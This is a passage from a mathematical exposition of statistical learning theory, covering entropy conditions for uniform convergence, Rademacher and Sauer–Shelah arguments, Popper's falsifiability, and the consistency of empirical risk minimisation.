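For any fixed ε both terms tend to 0, so sublinear entropy implies two-sided uniform convergence.

Now suppose the entropy rate c is positive. By the concentration lemma, ln N₂ₙ is then close to 2cn on nearly every sample of 2n examples, and the union bound is roughly

2 exp((2c − ε²/8)n).

This tends to 0 only if ε is greater than 4√c. Below that value, nearly all samples have too many patterns for the exponents to cancel, so the group of samples that was supposed to be rare has a probability tending to 1. For ε = 0.1, this happens at c = 0.000625, less than a thousandth of the largest possible rate.

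A small positive rate does not ruin everything. For the finite sets under the mixed distribution, where c is 0.0069, the argument still shows that gaps above about 0.33 become rare. But uniform convergence requires the same for every ε > 0, and if c is positive, some ε always lies below 4√c. (A union bound can be far too pessimistic, so its failure here does not prove that convergence fails.)

Even when c is 0, ln N₂ₙ can exceed ε²n/8 at finite sample sizes. Take all subsets of the positive whole numbers, with pₖ proportional to 1/k². If n = 10,000, a sample of 2n = 20,000 contains about 195 different numbers, so ln N₂ₙ is about 195 ln 2, or 135. ε²n/8 exceeds 135 only when ε is above 0.33.

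### A shorter proof with random signs

Textbooks now usually bound the expected value of D instead of its tail probability. The second sample stays, but in place of a full shuffle, we toss a fair coin for each i to decide whether to swap the i-th example of the first sample with the i-th example of the second. Let σᵢ be +1 or −1 according to the coin. These are called Rademacher signs. Write Lᵢ(f) and Lᵢ′(f) for the losses of f on the two examples. Then

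E D ≤ E D′ = E sup |(1/n) Σ σᵢ(Lᵢ′(f) − Lᵢ(f))| ≤ 2 E sup |(1/n) Σ σᵢLᵢ(f)|.

The first inequality holds for every sample size because R(f) is the average of Rₙ′(f) over all second samples, and the largest absolute value of an average is at most the average of the largest absolute values. The equality holds because swapping two draws from the same distribution doesn't change their joint distribution. The last inequality uses the triangle inequality to separate the two samples, which contribute equal amounts. We can then write the bound using only the first sample, so the final bound will contain H(n) where the 1971 bound has H(2n).

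Without its factor of 2, the last expression measures how well the class can fit random noise, as Bousquet and colleagues explain. If the class shatters the sample, some function errs exactly on the points with sign +1 and another exactly on those with sign −1, so the value is at least 1/2. For a class with one function, the value is of order 1/√n.

Massart's finite-class lemma covers everything in between. Take M vectors a = (a₁, …, aₙ), each with a₁² + … + aₙ² ≤ n. Then

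E max (1/n) Σ σᵢaᵢ ≤ √(2 ln M / n),

where the maximum runs over the M vectors. To prove this, let Z be the largest of the M sums Σ σᵢaᵢ and let s be any positive number. Jensen's inequality gives exp(s E Z) ≤ E exp(sZ), and exp(sZ) is at most the sum of the M exponentials exp(s Σ σᵢaᵢ). Because the signs are independent, the expected value of each exponential is a product of factors (e^(saᵢ) + e^(−saᵢ))/2. Each factor is at most exp(s²aᵢ²/2), so the product is at most exp(s²n/2). Hence

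E Z ≤ (ln M)/s + sn/2.

Choosing s = √(2 ln M / n) makes the right-hand side √(2n ln M), and dividing by n finishes the proof.

To apply the lemma, fix the sample. The class produces N loss vectors with entries 0 and 1, each short enough for the lemma. The absolute value of a sum is the larger of the sum and its negative, so we add the negatives of these vectors and have at most 2N. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses the same steps to bound the statistical error of neural networks, explains the 2 inside the logarithm in this way. The expected value over the signs is therefore at most √(2(ln N + ln 2)/n). It remains to average over samples. The square root is concave, so the average of the roots is at most the root of the average, and the average of ln N is H(n). This gives

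E D ≤ 2 √(2(H(n) + ln 2)/n).

If H(n)/n tends to 0, so does E D. By Markov's inequality, the probability that D exceeds a fixed ε > 0 is at most E D/ε, which also tends to 0. Samples with many patterns need no separate treatment because the lemma averages the logarithm of the pattern count N over samples, whereas the union bound of 1971 leads to an average of N itself.

### Measurability

Both proofs use the probability or the expected value of a supremum over the class. These may not exist for an uncountable class, because the supremum of uncountably many measurable functions need not be measurable. Vapnik and Chervonenkis assume that D, D′ and the pattern count are measurable. Younes instead assumes that each supremum is the limit of maxima over a growing sequence of finite subsets of the class.

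Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, had to spell out such conditions. They wrote the random-signs proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They prove their theorem first for countable classes, then extend it to classes with a continuous parameter, provided that a countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to all the others and that the function's value at each input varies continuously with the parameter.

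Thresholds do not meet that last requirement, since the label of x jumps when the threshold passes x, but we can still restrict the class to rational thresholds, which are countable, without changing D. The restriction works because when rational thresholds approach t from below, their labels on any given sample eventually agree with those of t, and their population errors converge to that of t.

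### What the bounds give in numbers

The table applies the random-signs bound to four classes from the previous section.

| Class and inputs | H(n) at n = 10,000 | Bound on E D at n = 10,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, uniform inputs | 9.2 | 0.089 | 0.011 |
| Half-planes, no three points on a line | 18.4 | 0.124 | 0.015 |
| All subsets of the whole numbers, pₖ proportional to 1/k² | 95.8 | 0.278 | 0.088 |
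| Finite sets, uniform inputs | 6,931 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

D never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when H(n)/n is below about 1/8. H(n)/n never falls that low for the class of finite sets. For subsets of the whole numbers with pₖ proportional to 1/k^1.1, D tends to 0, but the bound is still about 1.4 at a million examples.

The 1971 bound tells us how many examples make D at most ε with a given probability. For thresholds with ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, we need 4(2n + 1) exp(−n/800) to be at most 0.05, which takes about 11,550 examples. To get a comparable figure from the newer bound, we also need to limit how far D can rise above its expected value, which we can do with McDiarmid's inequality. If changing any one of n independent examples changes a quantity by at most 1/n, then the quantity exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). D has this property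 because each example has a weight of 1/n in the empirical error. Sonoda and colleagues point out that McDiarmid's inequality requires only independence, while the symmetrization step with the second sample also uses identical distribution. Combining the newer bound with McDiarmid's inequality gives about 10,300 examples, so the shorter proof improves only slightly on the 1971 result here.

Subtracting 1/2 from every loss gives a larger improvement. D stays the same, because the empirical and population errors both fall by 1/2, but the loss vectors now have entries ±1/2 instead of 0 and 1, which halves the bound from Massart's lemma. This removes the factor 2 in front of the square root and reduces the number of examples needed to about 2,900.

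Even this is far more than the threshold problem requires. When the labels follow the threshold 0.5 without noise, D is at most twice the largest gap in Glivenko's theorem. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a sharp quantitative form of that theorem, shows that about 740 examples suffice. The bound is looser still for the whole numbers with pₖ proportional to 1/k². If each number has a fixed correct label, D is half the sum over all numbers of the absolute difference between frequency and probability. At n = 10,000, adding up the expected differences gives an E D below 0.03, about a tenth of the 0.278 in the table. Much of the excess arises because H(n) counts every number in the sample equally. A number that has occurred once doubles the pattern count just as a very common number does, although its label can change the empirical error by only 1/10,000.

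## What goes wrong when the entropy grows linearly

When the entropy rate c is positive, D does not tend to 0. The proofs above don't establish this, since their bounds could simply be loose, but Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved it in 1971. They showed that there is an ε > 0 such that D exceeds ε with probability tending to 1. So for nearly every large sample, some function in the class has an error rate on the sample that differs from its true error rate by more than ε. Their proof first shows that a class with exponentially many patterns must shatter a fixed fraction of the sample. It then uses the shattered points to find a function whose error rates on two halves of the data differ.

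### From many patterns to a shattered set

If c is positive, the pattern count N grows exponentially on nearly every large sample. It is not obvious that this produces a sizeable shattered set, since the patterns might differ from one another without ever covering all labellings of the same few points. A combinatorial lemma rules this out. Write C(n, k) for the number of k-point subsets of n points. If a class produces more than

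C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

patterns on n points, then it shatters some d + 1 of them.

A slightly stronger statement is easier to prove: N patterns on n points shatter at least N different subsets of the points, counting the empty set. With no points, there is one pattern and one shattered set. For the induction step, we divide the patterns on the first n − 1 points as in the discussion of how free the next label is. If *a* of them determine the last label and *b* leave it open, then N = *a* + 2*b*. By induction, these *a* + *b* patterns shatter at least *a* + *b* subsets of the n − 1 points. The *b* open patterns alone shatter at least *b* subsets, and we can add the last point to each of these because its label is free. The enlarged subsets are new because they contain the last point, so the total is at least *a* + 2*b* = N. Only C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) subsets have d points or fewer,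 so if N is larger than that, some shattered subset has at least d + 1 points.

Thresholds show that the bound is sharp for d = 1. They produce 11 patterns on ten points, which equals the bound of 1 + 10, and they shatter no pair, because no threshold labels the left point 1 and the right point 0. Adding any twelfth pattern would cause some pair to be shattered.

*VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025) proves the lemma quite differently, using linear algebra. A nonzero polynomial of low degree cannot vanish everywhere outside a set of patterns with small VC dimension, so the class must miss at least as many patterns as the dimension of the space of these low-degree polynomials.

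### Who proved the lemma first

Most textbooks name the lemma after Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, who published it in 1972, and some add Micha Perles. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had stated a version without proof as the first theorem of their 1968 announcement, and their 1971 paper proves it by an induction with the same split into *a* and *b*. Their version is weaker by one term, since it needs C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d + 1) patterns to guarantee d + 1 shattered points. For example, half-planes produce 92 patterns on ten points. This is enough for Sauer's version to guarantee three shattered points, which takes more than 56 patterns. The 1971 version needs 176 patterns to guarantee three, so here it guarantees only two. *On the Column Number of Delta-Modular Matrices* (2026) names the lemma after Sauer, Shelah and Perles but notes the earlier, slightly weaker proof.

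In *About the origins of the VC lemma*, Bottou (2011) questions the usual account that the lemma was discovered independently, because simultaneous discoveries tend to happen when many teams work on the same problem, and few people worked on learning theory at the time. In the commentary on the 1968 paper, Bottou suggests that the announcement and Richard Dudley's 1969 review of it reached prominent mathematicians, who passed the question to collaborators, but concedes that nobody can establish this with certainty.

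The order of publication is clear, and so is Sauer's priority for the sharp bound, but the evidence is too thin to show whether the idea travelled from Moscow. In his paper, Sauer credits Paul Erdős with passing on the question in Nice, but doesn't name whoever first asked it. When Bottou enquired much later, Sauer remembered Erdős raising the question on a visit to Calgary, but not where it had come from. Sauer had also heard that Shelah asked Perles for a proof, that both then forgot about it, and that Shelah asked again. However, *On the Vapnik-Chevonenkis-Sauer lemma* observes that Sauer and Shelah wanted the result for very different purposes, which makes it more plausible that the question arose more than once.

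### A fixed fraction of almost every sample

For the necessity proof, d has to grow in proportion to n. For q between 0 and 1/2, let

h(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

the Shannon entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The sum of C(n, k) over all k ≤ qn is then at most e^(n h(q)). To see this, toss the coin n times. Any particular sequence with at most qn heads has probability at least e^(−n h(q)), because heads are no likelier than tails. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there are at most e^(n h(q)) such sequences.

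Now choose q so that h(q) < c. By the concentration lemma, N exceeds e^(n h(q)) on nearly every large sample, so the class shatters at least qn of the n points. Since q depends only on c, any positive rate lets the class produce every possible labelling of a fixed fraction of the points in almost every large sample, although we cannot tell from the lemma which points these are.

### Matching a random split

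To show that this freedom produces a gap between error rates, Vapnik and Chervonenkis again draw 2n examples and split them at random into two halves. If D ≤ ε on both halves, every function's error rates on the two halves differ by at most 2ε. So it is enough to find a function whose error rates differ by more than 2ε.

On nearly every set of 2n examples, the class shatters some set S of about 2qn points. About half of S lands in each half of the split. Since the class can label S in every way, it contains a function f that errs on every point of S in the first half and on none in the second. The points of S therefore contribute about q to the difference between f's error rates on the two halves.

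The errors of f outside S don't cancel this difference, because we chose f by looking only at how the split divides S. Given the number of points of S in each half, the other points still fall at random, so the errors of f among them divide almost evenly. By Chebyshev's inequality, the imbalance is of order √n errors, which is negligible after division by n. In the sufficiency proof we had to fix the functions before the split, but here we choose f afterwards, from a class rich enough to contain a function that matches whatever split occurs.

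So D′, the largest difference between the halves, exceeds 2ε with probability tending to 1 for every ε < q/2. The halves are independent samples, which gives

P(D ≤ ε)² ≤ P(D′ ≤ 2ε) → 0.

Hence D exceeds ε with probability tending to 1.

The 1971 paper has smaller constants. With c in bits, it requires q < 1/4 and q log₂(2e/q) < c, and it proves the result for ε < q/7. The condition involving c comes from a cruder estimate of the binomial sum. The 7 arises because the paper keeps only splits where the number of points of S in the first half lies between 7εn and (q + ε)n. That number is close to qn, so nearly all splits qualify once 7ε < q. The theorem needs the result for only one positive ε.

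### The version with random signs

Random signs give a shorter proof, which bounds the expected gap. The symmetrization step of the previous section also works in reverse:

E sup |(1/n) Σ σᵢLᵢ(f)| ≤ 2 E D + 1/√n.

To derive it, we subtract R(f) from each loss. This changes the sum by at most |(1/n) Σ σᵢ|, whose expected value is at most 1/√n. We then replace R(f) by the losses on a second sample, which can only increase the expected supremum. The signs now only swap examples between the samples, so the expected supremum is E D′, which is at most 2 E D.

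Suppose the class shatters qn of the sample points. Choose a function that errs on the shattered points with sign +1 and on none of those with sign −1. About half of the shattered points have sign +1, so they contribute q/2 on average. The other points contribute 0 on average, because their signs are independent of the choice of function. The left-hand side is therefore at least q/2, and

E D ≥ q/4 − 1/(2√n),

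apart from a correction for the rare samples on which the class shatters fewer points. In the limit, E D cannot fall below q/4.

The converse also holds. If the average over signs is at least δ on some sample, Massart's lemma gives ln(2N) ≥ δ²n/2, so the class has enough patterns on the sample to force a large shattered subset. *Discrepancy, Chaining and Subgaussian Processes* cites a sharper result, that this subset has size at least a constant times δ²n.

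### Half a bit per example

Suppose the entropy rate is half a bit per example, so c = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347. Solving h(q) = c gives q ≈ 0.11. The class then shatters a subset containing about 11% of the points in almost every large sample. By the random-signs bound, the expected gap is at least about 0.027, however much data the learner collects. The random split gives 0.055 with the same q. With the 1971 constants, q is about 0.083 and the guaranteed gap is only about 0.012.

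The actual gap can be much larger. Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1], and let the class consist of the indicator functions of finite subsets of [0, a]. A sample of size n contains on average na points from [0, a]. Functions in the class can take any combination of values on these points and are 0 on the rest of the sample, so H(n) = na ln 2 and the rate is exactly a ln 2. If the correct label is always 0, every function has population error 0, but one of them is wrong at every sample point in [0, a]. D is then the fraction of the sample that lies in [0, a], which tends to a.

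| a | Entropy rate in bits | Fraction q from the lemma | Lower bound q/4 | Limit of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.027 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.0032 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

Most of the looseness in the bound comes from the combinatorial lemma, which must hold for the worst arrangement of patterns. In this example the class shatters a fraction a of the sample. Given this true fraction, the factor of one half from the random-split argument cannot be improved. If the correct labels are fair coin flips, every function has population error 1/2. The most misleading function gets all the points in [0, a] right or all of them wrong, so the gap between its empirical and population errors is a/2.

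### A region where every labelling fits

The class of finite subsets of [0, a] can give the sample points in [0, a] any labels. The combinatorial lemma does not imply that every class with c > 0 has a fixed region like this, because the shattered points could lie somewhere different in each sample. A theorem that Vapnik and Chervonenkis published in 1989 shows that such a region always exists. It has positive probability, and for almost every sample of every size, the class can give the sample points in it any labels.

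The region's probability p is at most c/ln 2. A sample of n examples has pn points in the region on average, and each of them doubles the number of patterns, so H(n) is at least pn ln 2. If the entropy grows by half a bit per example, the region can cover at most half of the probability. This lower bound on H(n) also proves the converse of the theorem, since any such region makes c positive. There may be more than one such region. If the class consists of the finite sets that lie entirely in the left half of the interval or entirely in the right half, each half is such a region. Their union is not, because no function in the class has value 1 at points in both halves.

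Michel Talagrand had identified the same kind of region in 1987 without counting patterns. Pestov (2010), in *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks*, calls it a witness of irregularity, which is a set A of positive probability such that, for every n, the class shatters almost every n-tuple of points from A. Talagrand proved that uniform convergence holds exactly when no witness exists. This condition is equivalent to the entropy condition, but it depends on whether a bad region exists rather than on a limit of averages over samples. Talagrand later simplified the difficult original proofs in *The Glivenko-Cantelli problem, ten years later* (1996).

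A witness cannot contain any point of positive probability, because repeats of that point must share a label. If P is concentrated on countably many points, then no witness exists and D tends to 0 for every class, as in the earlier calculation for subsets of the whole numbers. But if P has no points of positive probability, D does not tend to 0 for the class of all finite sets, as van Handel notes in *The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property* (2010).

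Pestov gives a countable class of sets with positive length that fails as badly as the uncountable class of finite sets, which all have probability 0. For each whole number k, Pestov divides the interval into k equal pieces and takes all unions of fewer than √k pieces. Given any n distinct points, a large enough k puts them in separate pieces and allows at least n pieces in a union, so the class shatters them. Each union has total length below 1/√k, so by increasing k we can find one that contains the whole sample and has probability as close to 0 as we like under the uniform distribution. D is therefore 1 under that distribution.

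An example in Caramanis's *Uniform Glivenko–Cantelli Classes* (2000) shows that both tests need measurability assumptions. In it, an uncountable set of inputs is ordered so that only countably many inputs precede any given one, and P gives every countable set probability 0. The class consists of the initial segments of this order. Like thresholds, they produce at most n + 1 patterns and shatter no pair. But the segment that ends at the last sample point in this order contains the whole sample and has probability 0, so the gap between frequency and probability is 1 at every sample size. The proof with a second sample fails because the set of pairs in which the first input precedes the second is not measurable, so D′ has no probability distribution.

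### One growing sample

Steele's 1978 proof follows a single sample as it grows, whereas Vapnik and Chervonenkis compare separate samples of different sizes. The proof relies on Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem, which implies that if a quantity is subadditive on every sample and bounded per example, then for independent examples from P, the quantity divided by the sample size n converges almost surely to a constant.

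The random entropy ln N, the size of the largest shattered subset and nD are all subadditive. For the shattered subset, this is because if we cut the sample into two blocks, the part of a shattered set in each block is itself shattered. For nD, it is because the difference between a function's actual and expected number of errors on the whole sample is the sum of the differences on the two blocks. Dividing each quantity by n and letting n grow gives three limits: the entropy rate c, the shattered fraction s and the limiting gap d. These are connected by inequalities already proved. A shattered set of k points has 2ᵏ patterns, so s ln 2 ≤ c. The combinatorial lemma gives c ≤ h(s) for s up to 1/2, and the random split gives d ≥ s/2. Since d = 0 when c = 0, the three limits are either all zero or all positive.

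D therefore converges for every class and every P, on almost every sequence of examples, and the entropy condition determines whether the limit is 0. Steele estimated such limits for convex sets, algebraic regions and lower layers (sets that contain everything below and to the left of each of their points).

### Popper and non-falsifiable classes

Vapnik connects these results with the philosophy of Karl Popper, who held in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Vapnik's example is that meteorology rules out a tropical rainstorm followed by snow on a July day in New Jersey, so observing that weather would refute it. If astrologers could use the stars to explain any weather, no weather could refute astrology.

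In this analogy, the class of functions corresponds to the theory, and a labelled sample refutes it if no function in the class fits all the labels. At the maximum rate, c = ln 2, the class shatters almost every sample, so no labels can refute it, and ERM achieves an empirical error of 0 whatever the population error. Vapnik calls this complete non-falsifiability. If 0 < c < ln 2, the class is partially non-falsifiable, because labels on points in the special region can never refute it.

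Popper's idea fits the complete case well, but the partial case less well. For example, a single point above 1/2 with label 1 refutes the class of finite subsets of [0, 1/2]. If ten of 20 sample points lie in [0, 1/2], the class fits only 2¹⁰ of the 2²⁰ possible labellings, or about one in a thousand. The class is therefore falsifiable by Popper's criterion, yet D tends to 1/2 when the correct label is always 0. Popper's criterion excludes only the classes with c = ln 2, while uniform convergence fails for every class with c > 0.

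*Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) compares the VC dimension with a "dimension" that Popper defined for theories. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, while Popper's dimension is one less than the size of the smallest set that it does not shatter. For straight lines that separate points in a plane, the VC dimension is 3, but Popper's is 2, because no line can separate three collinear points labelled 1, 0, 1 in order. For separating hyperplanes in d dimensions, the VC dimension is d + 1, but Popper's is still 2. Popper seems to have overlooked such special positions, since he gave elliptical orbits dimension five although three collinear observations would refute them.

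Corfield and colleagues point out that if nobody can measure positions exactly, nobody can observe perfectly collinear points, and Popper's dimension and the VC dimension then agree for half-spaces. Even with exact measurement, collinear points don't affect the VC entropy if the distribution has a density, because samples containing three of them have probability 0. Popper's dimension depends on the hardest set of each size to shatter and the VC dimension on the easiest, while the entropy depends on typical samples.

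These notions differ for sine curves. Popper regarded sine curves as simple, but the classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(bx), with one parameter b > 0, have infinite VC dimension. They shatter any finite set of points that satisfy no linear relation with whole-number coefficients. Corfield and colleagues' claim that they shatter any finite set of distinct points is slightly too strong. For example, no b gives the inputs x, 2x, 3x and 4x the signs +, +, −, +, because the first three signs place the angle bx, up to full turns, between 60 and 90 degrees, where sin(4bx) is negative. Almost every sample from a distribution without repeated points satisfies no such relation, so the class has entropy rate ln 2. Random data therefore never refute the class, but an experimenter who can choose the inputs could refute it with these four.

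This supports the more charitable reading of Popper that Corfield and colleagues offer. Popper's scientist looks for the observation most likely to break a theory, whereas the learner in Vapnik's theory receives whatever examples P supplies. Corfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that a plane separates women from men by weight, height and waist. Given a woman at 60 kg, 160 cm and 80 cm and a man at 70 kg, 170 cm and 90 cm, a Popperian would look for a woman at 80 kg, 180 cm and 100 cm. The man's point would then lie on the line between the two women's, so no plane could separate them correctly. Seldin and Schölkopf develop the same distinction in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*. They find concepts closer to Popper's, though still distant, in learning with membership queries, where the learner picks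 an input and asks for its label.

Popper also held that a theory covering more cases is easier to refute. Enlarging the domain can raise the VC dimension but never lower it, so by that measure the class can only look harder to refute. Corfield and colleagues note that the VC entropy may rise or fall, because the distribution changes too. For the finite subsets of [0, a], it falls, as Popper's view would suggest. The rate is ln 2 when the inputs are uniform on [0, a], but only a ln 2 when they are uniform on [0, 1], because the class makes definite predictions above a.

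The deepest disagreement is over what a theory gains by surviving tests. Popper denied that success makes a theory more probable, and Corfield and colleagues find nothing in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* about how far one can trust the predictions of a well-tested theory. They suggest that a bound on future error might have satisfied him, since it concerns a rule's accuracy and assigns no probability to the rule's truth. This is speculative, and the bound covers new examples only if they come from the same distribution P, whereas Popper valued theories for risky predictions about cases unlike those already observed.

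## What the condition settles about empirical risk minimisation

Two-sided uniform convergence holds exactly when the entropy rate is zero, and it makes ERM consistent. Writers often merge these two facts into the claim that ERM is consistent exactly when the entropy rate is zero. In the 1999 overview, for example, Vapnik calls a zero entropy rate necessary and sufficient for consistency. In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik calls it only sufficient and mentions a slightly different condition that is both necessary and sufficient, although a recap on the same page returns to the stronger wording.

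Vapnik's entropy condition is sufficient for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) to be consistent, but not necessary. ERM can be consistent even when the entropy rate has its largest possible value. This is because the condition is equivalent to two-sided uniform convergence, which also rules out functions whose empirical risk is far above their true risk, and gaps in that direction do not lead ERM to choose a bad function.

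### One class with different labels

Let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1], and let the class again consist of the functions that are 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere. Then H(n) = n ln 2, whatever the correct labels are.

Suppose first that the correct label is always 0, so that every function has population error 0. ERM picks a function that makes no mistakes on the sample, such as the one that is 0 everywhere. Its empirical and population errors are both 0, so ERM is consistent. D is still 1, because the function that is 1 at exactly the sample points has empirical error 1 and population error 0. ERM minimises empirical error, so it never picks this function.

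If the correct label is always 1, ERM picks a function with empirical error 0 although every function in the class has population error 1. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, treats the link between empirical error and population error as a guarantee in its own right, called "what-you-see-is-what-you-get". This guarantee matters because a learner normally recognises an unsuitable class by its high empirical error.

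Between these extremes, suppose each label is 1 with probability q, independently of the input. Every function then has population error q, while ERM still reaches an empirical error of 0. For q = 0.01, D is 0.99, but the empirical error is only 0.01 below the population error. The class and the inputs are the same in all three cases, so H(n) is too. A condition on H(n) alone therefore cannot determine whether ERM is consistent for a particular labelling.

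ERM can also fail when the class contains a perfect function. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*, adds the cofinite sets to the class, which leave out only finitely many points. If the correct label is always 1, the function that is 1 everywhere is never wrong. But the function that is 1 only at the sample points also has empirical error 0, so ERM may return it even though its population error is 1.

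| Class | Correct label | Empirical error of the function ERM picks | Its population error | Lowest population error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite sets | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finite sets | always 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finite sets | 1 with probability q | 0 | q | q |
| Finite and cofinite sets | always 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

### Trivial and nontrivial consistency

Consistency can also depend on a single function in the class, which Vapnik calls trivial consistency. If ERM is inconsistent for a class, adding one function φ whose loss on every example is below all the others' makes it consistent, however rich the class is, because ERM then always picks φ. For instance, suppose the class has one function for each finite set A, with a loss of 1/2 on A and 1 elsewhere, and φ has a loss of 1/4 everywhere. Without φ, the function ERM picks has an empirical risk of 1/2 but a true risk of 1, whereas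 φ has a risk of 1/4 on both measures.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that this cannot happen in binary classification with a very rich class. Under 0-1 loss, a perfect function at best ties with others on the sample, as with the cofinite sets, and ERM may choose a worse function from among them.

To exclude trivial cases, Vapnik requires more than success on the whole class. For a number c, let F(c) be the set of functions in F with population error at least c. ERM is nontrivially consistent if, for every c for which F(c) is not empty,

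inf Rₙ(f) → inf R(f) in probability, with both infima taken over F(c).

After we discard all the functions with population error below c, the lowest empirical error among the rest must therefore still converge to their lowest population error. In the example with φ, the failure shows once we discard φ. With finite and cofinite sets and all labels 1, taking c = 1 leaves only the finite sets, whose lowest empirical error is 0 and whose lowest population error is 1.

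This definition is stated in terms of empirical minima, but it ensures that ERM picks a good function. Let c be the lowest population error in the class plus ε. In a large sample, the lowest empirical error in the whole class is close to c − ε, while the lowest in F(c) is close to c or higher. ERM therefore picks a function outside F(c), whose population error is less than ε above the lowest in the class.

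For finite sets with all labels 0, every function has population error 0, so there are no better functions to discard, and ERM is nontrivially consistent. The entropy condition is therefore not necessary for consistency, even under Vapnik's stricter definition.

### The key theorem

The condition that ERM does need is one-sided uniform convergence, which requires that for every ε > 0,

P(sup [R(f) − Rₙ(f)] > ε) → 0,

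where the supremum runs over F. This forbids only empirical errors that are too low. In 1989 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if the population errors all lie between two fixed bounds, ERM is nontrivially consistent exactly when one-sided uniform convergence holds. Vapnik calls this the key theorem of learning theory. It applies to each distribution P separately.

Both directions have short proofs. Suppose first that one-sided convergence holds. For a fixed c, let m be the lowest population error in F(c). With high probability, no function has an empirical error more than ε below its population error, so no function in F(c) has an empirical error below m − ε. For the upper bound, let g be a function in F(c) with population error at most m + ε/2. Because g is fixed before sampling, the ordinary law of large numbers keeps Rₙ(g) below m + ε with high probability. The lowest empirical error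 in F(c) is therefore within ε of m with high probability. ERM does not need the other half of two-sided convergence because the upper bound only requires that the empirical error of the single function g not be too high.

For the converse, divide the range of population errors into finitely many bands of width at most ε/2. Suppose some f has Rₙ(f) < R(f) − ε, and let c be the lower end of the band that contains R(f). Then f belongs to F(c), and

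Rₙ(f) < c + ε/2 − ε = c − ε/2.

All functions in F(c) have population error at least c, so the lowest empirical error in F(c) is more than ε/2 below the lowest population error there. Under nontrivial consistency, the probability of such a gap tends to 0 for each c. With 0-1 loss and ε = 0.1 there are only 20 bands, so the probability of such a gap in at least one of them also tends to 0.

Maximum likelihood has its own version of the theorem, for a set of densities that all lie between two positive bounds. Nontrivial consistency here means that the method works whichever density in the set generates the data. It holds exactly when the losses −ln p converge uniformly on one side, and checking this convergence for a single density in the set is enough.

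### The one-sided entropy criterion

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also found an entropy criterion for one-sided convergence. The idea is to replace each loss function by a slightly smaller one and to measure the entropy of the replacements. Write L for the loss of a function in the class, as a function of the example. One-sided convergence holds exactly when, for all positive δ, η and ε, there is a second class of functions such that

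- every L has a companion L* in the second class with L* ≤ L everywhere and E(L − L*) ≤ δ;
- the entropy rate of the second class, at tolerance ε, is below η.

The companions may take values between 0 and 1, so the entropy counts their loss vectors only up to a tolerance of ε. A class with a single function has entropy 0 at any tolerance.

It is easy to see why the criterion is sufficient. The companion has a lower average on the sample than L, and its expected value is at most δ below that of L. Hence

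R(f) − Rₙ(f) ≤ δ + [expected value of L* − sample average of L*].

If the second class has a small enough entropy rate, the bracket is small for all companions at once on nearly every large sample. Proving that the criterion is necessary is much harder.

For the finite sets with all labels 0, the loss of each function is 1 on its finite set and 0 elsewhere. The zero function lies below all these losses and has the same expected value, so it can serve as the companion of each. The original class has the largest possible entropy rate, while the class of companions contains only the zero function and has rate 0.

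With all labels 1, the loss is 0 on the finite set A and 1 elsewhere. The zero function is now below the loss by 1 on average, so it cannot serve as a companion. No other choice of companions works either. Each companion must have an expected value of at least 1 − δ, but it cannot be positive on A. If the class of companions had a small entropy rate, the sample averages of all its functions would be close to their expected values on nearly every large sample. But when A contains the whole sample, the companion for that loss has a sample average of at most 0.

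### When the entropy condition is necessary

Under 0-1 loss, replacing every correct label y by 1 − y turns each loss L into 1 − L and reverses the sign of every gap R(f) − Rₙ(f). One-sided convergence for the reversed labels therefore gives convergence in the other direction for the original labels. The entropy H(n) is the same for both labellings. If ERM is nontrivially consistent for both, convergence is two-sided and the entropy rate must be zero. Conversely, a zero rate gives two-sided convergence for every labelling. So the entropy condition is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be nontrivially consistent for every labelling. If the rate is positive, ERM may be nontrivially consistent for one labelling, but it is then not so for the reverse, as with the finite sets when all labels change from 0 to 1.

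Labelling every point by an independent fair coin flip is enough to test the condition. All functions then have population error 1/2. If the entropy rate is positive, the class can fit any labels in some region of positive probability p. One of its functions is then correct at every sample point in that region and at about half of the others, so the lowest empirical error is at most about (1 − p)/2. ERM is therefore inconsistent even under the original definition. If the rate is zero, the lowest empirical error tends to 1/2, which matches the population error.

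Some classes, such as the half-planes or the finite and cofinite sets together, contain 1 − f whenever they contain f. For these classes, one-sided convergence implies two-sided convergence under any fixed labelling, because replacing f with 1 − f changes the sign of R(f) − Rₙ(f). The common claim about ERM is then correct for each labelling, provided that "consistent" means nontrivially consistent.

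### Learning from a finite cover

When ERM fails, another rule may still learn the class. The indicator functions of finite and cofinite sets are an extreme example. Suppose that some function in this class gives the correct labels and that no single input has positive probability. The first example then almost surely has label 0 if the function is 1 only on a finite set, and label 1 if it is 1 on a cofinite set. A learner that predicts the first example's label for every input therefore almost surely has population error 0 after one example, even though the entropy rate is ln 2 and D is 1 at every sample size.

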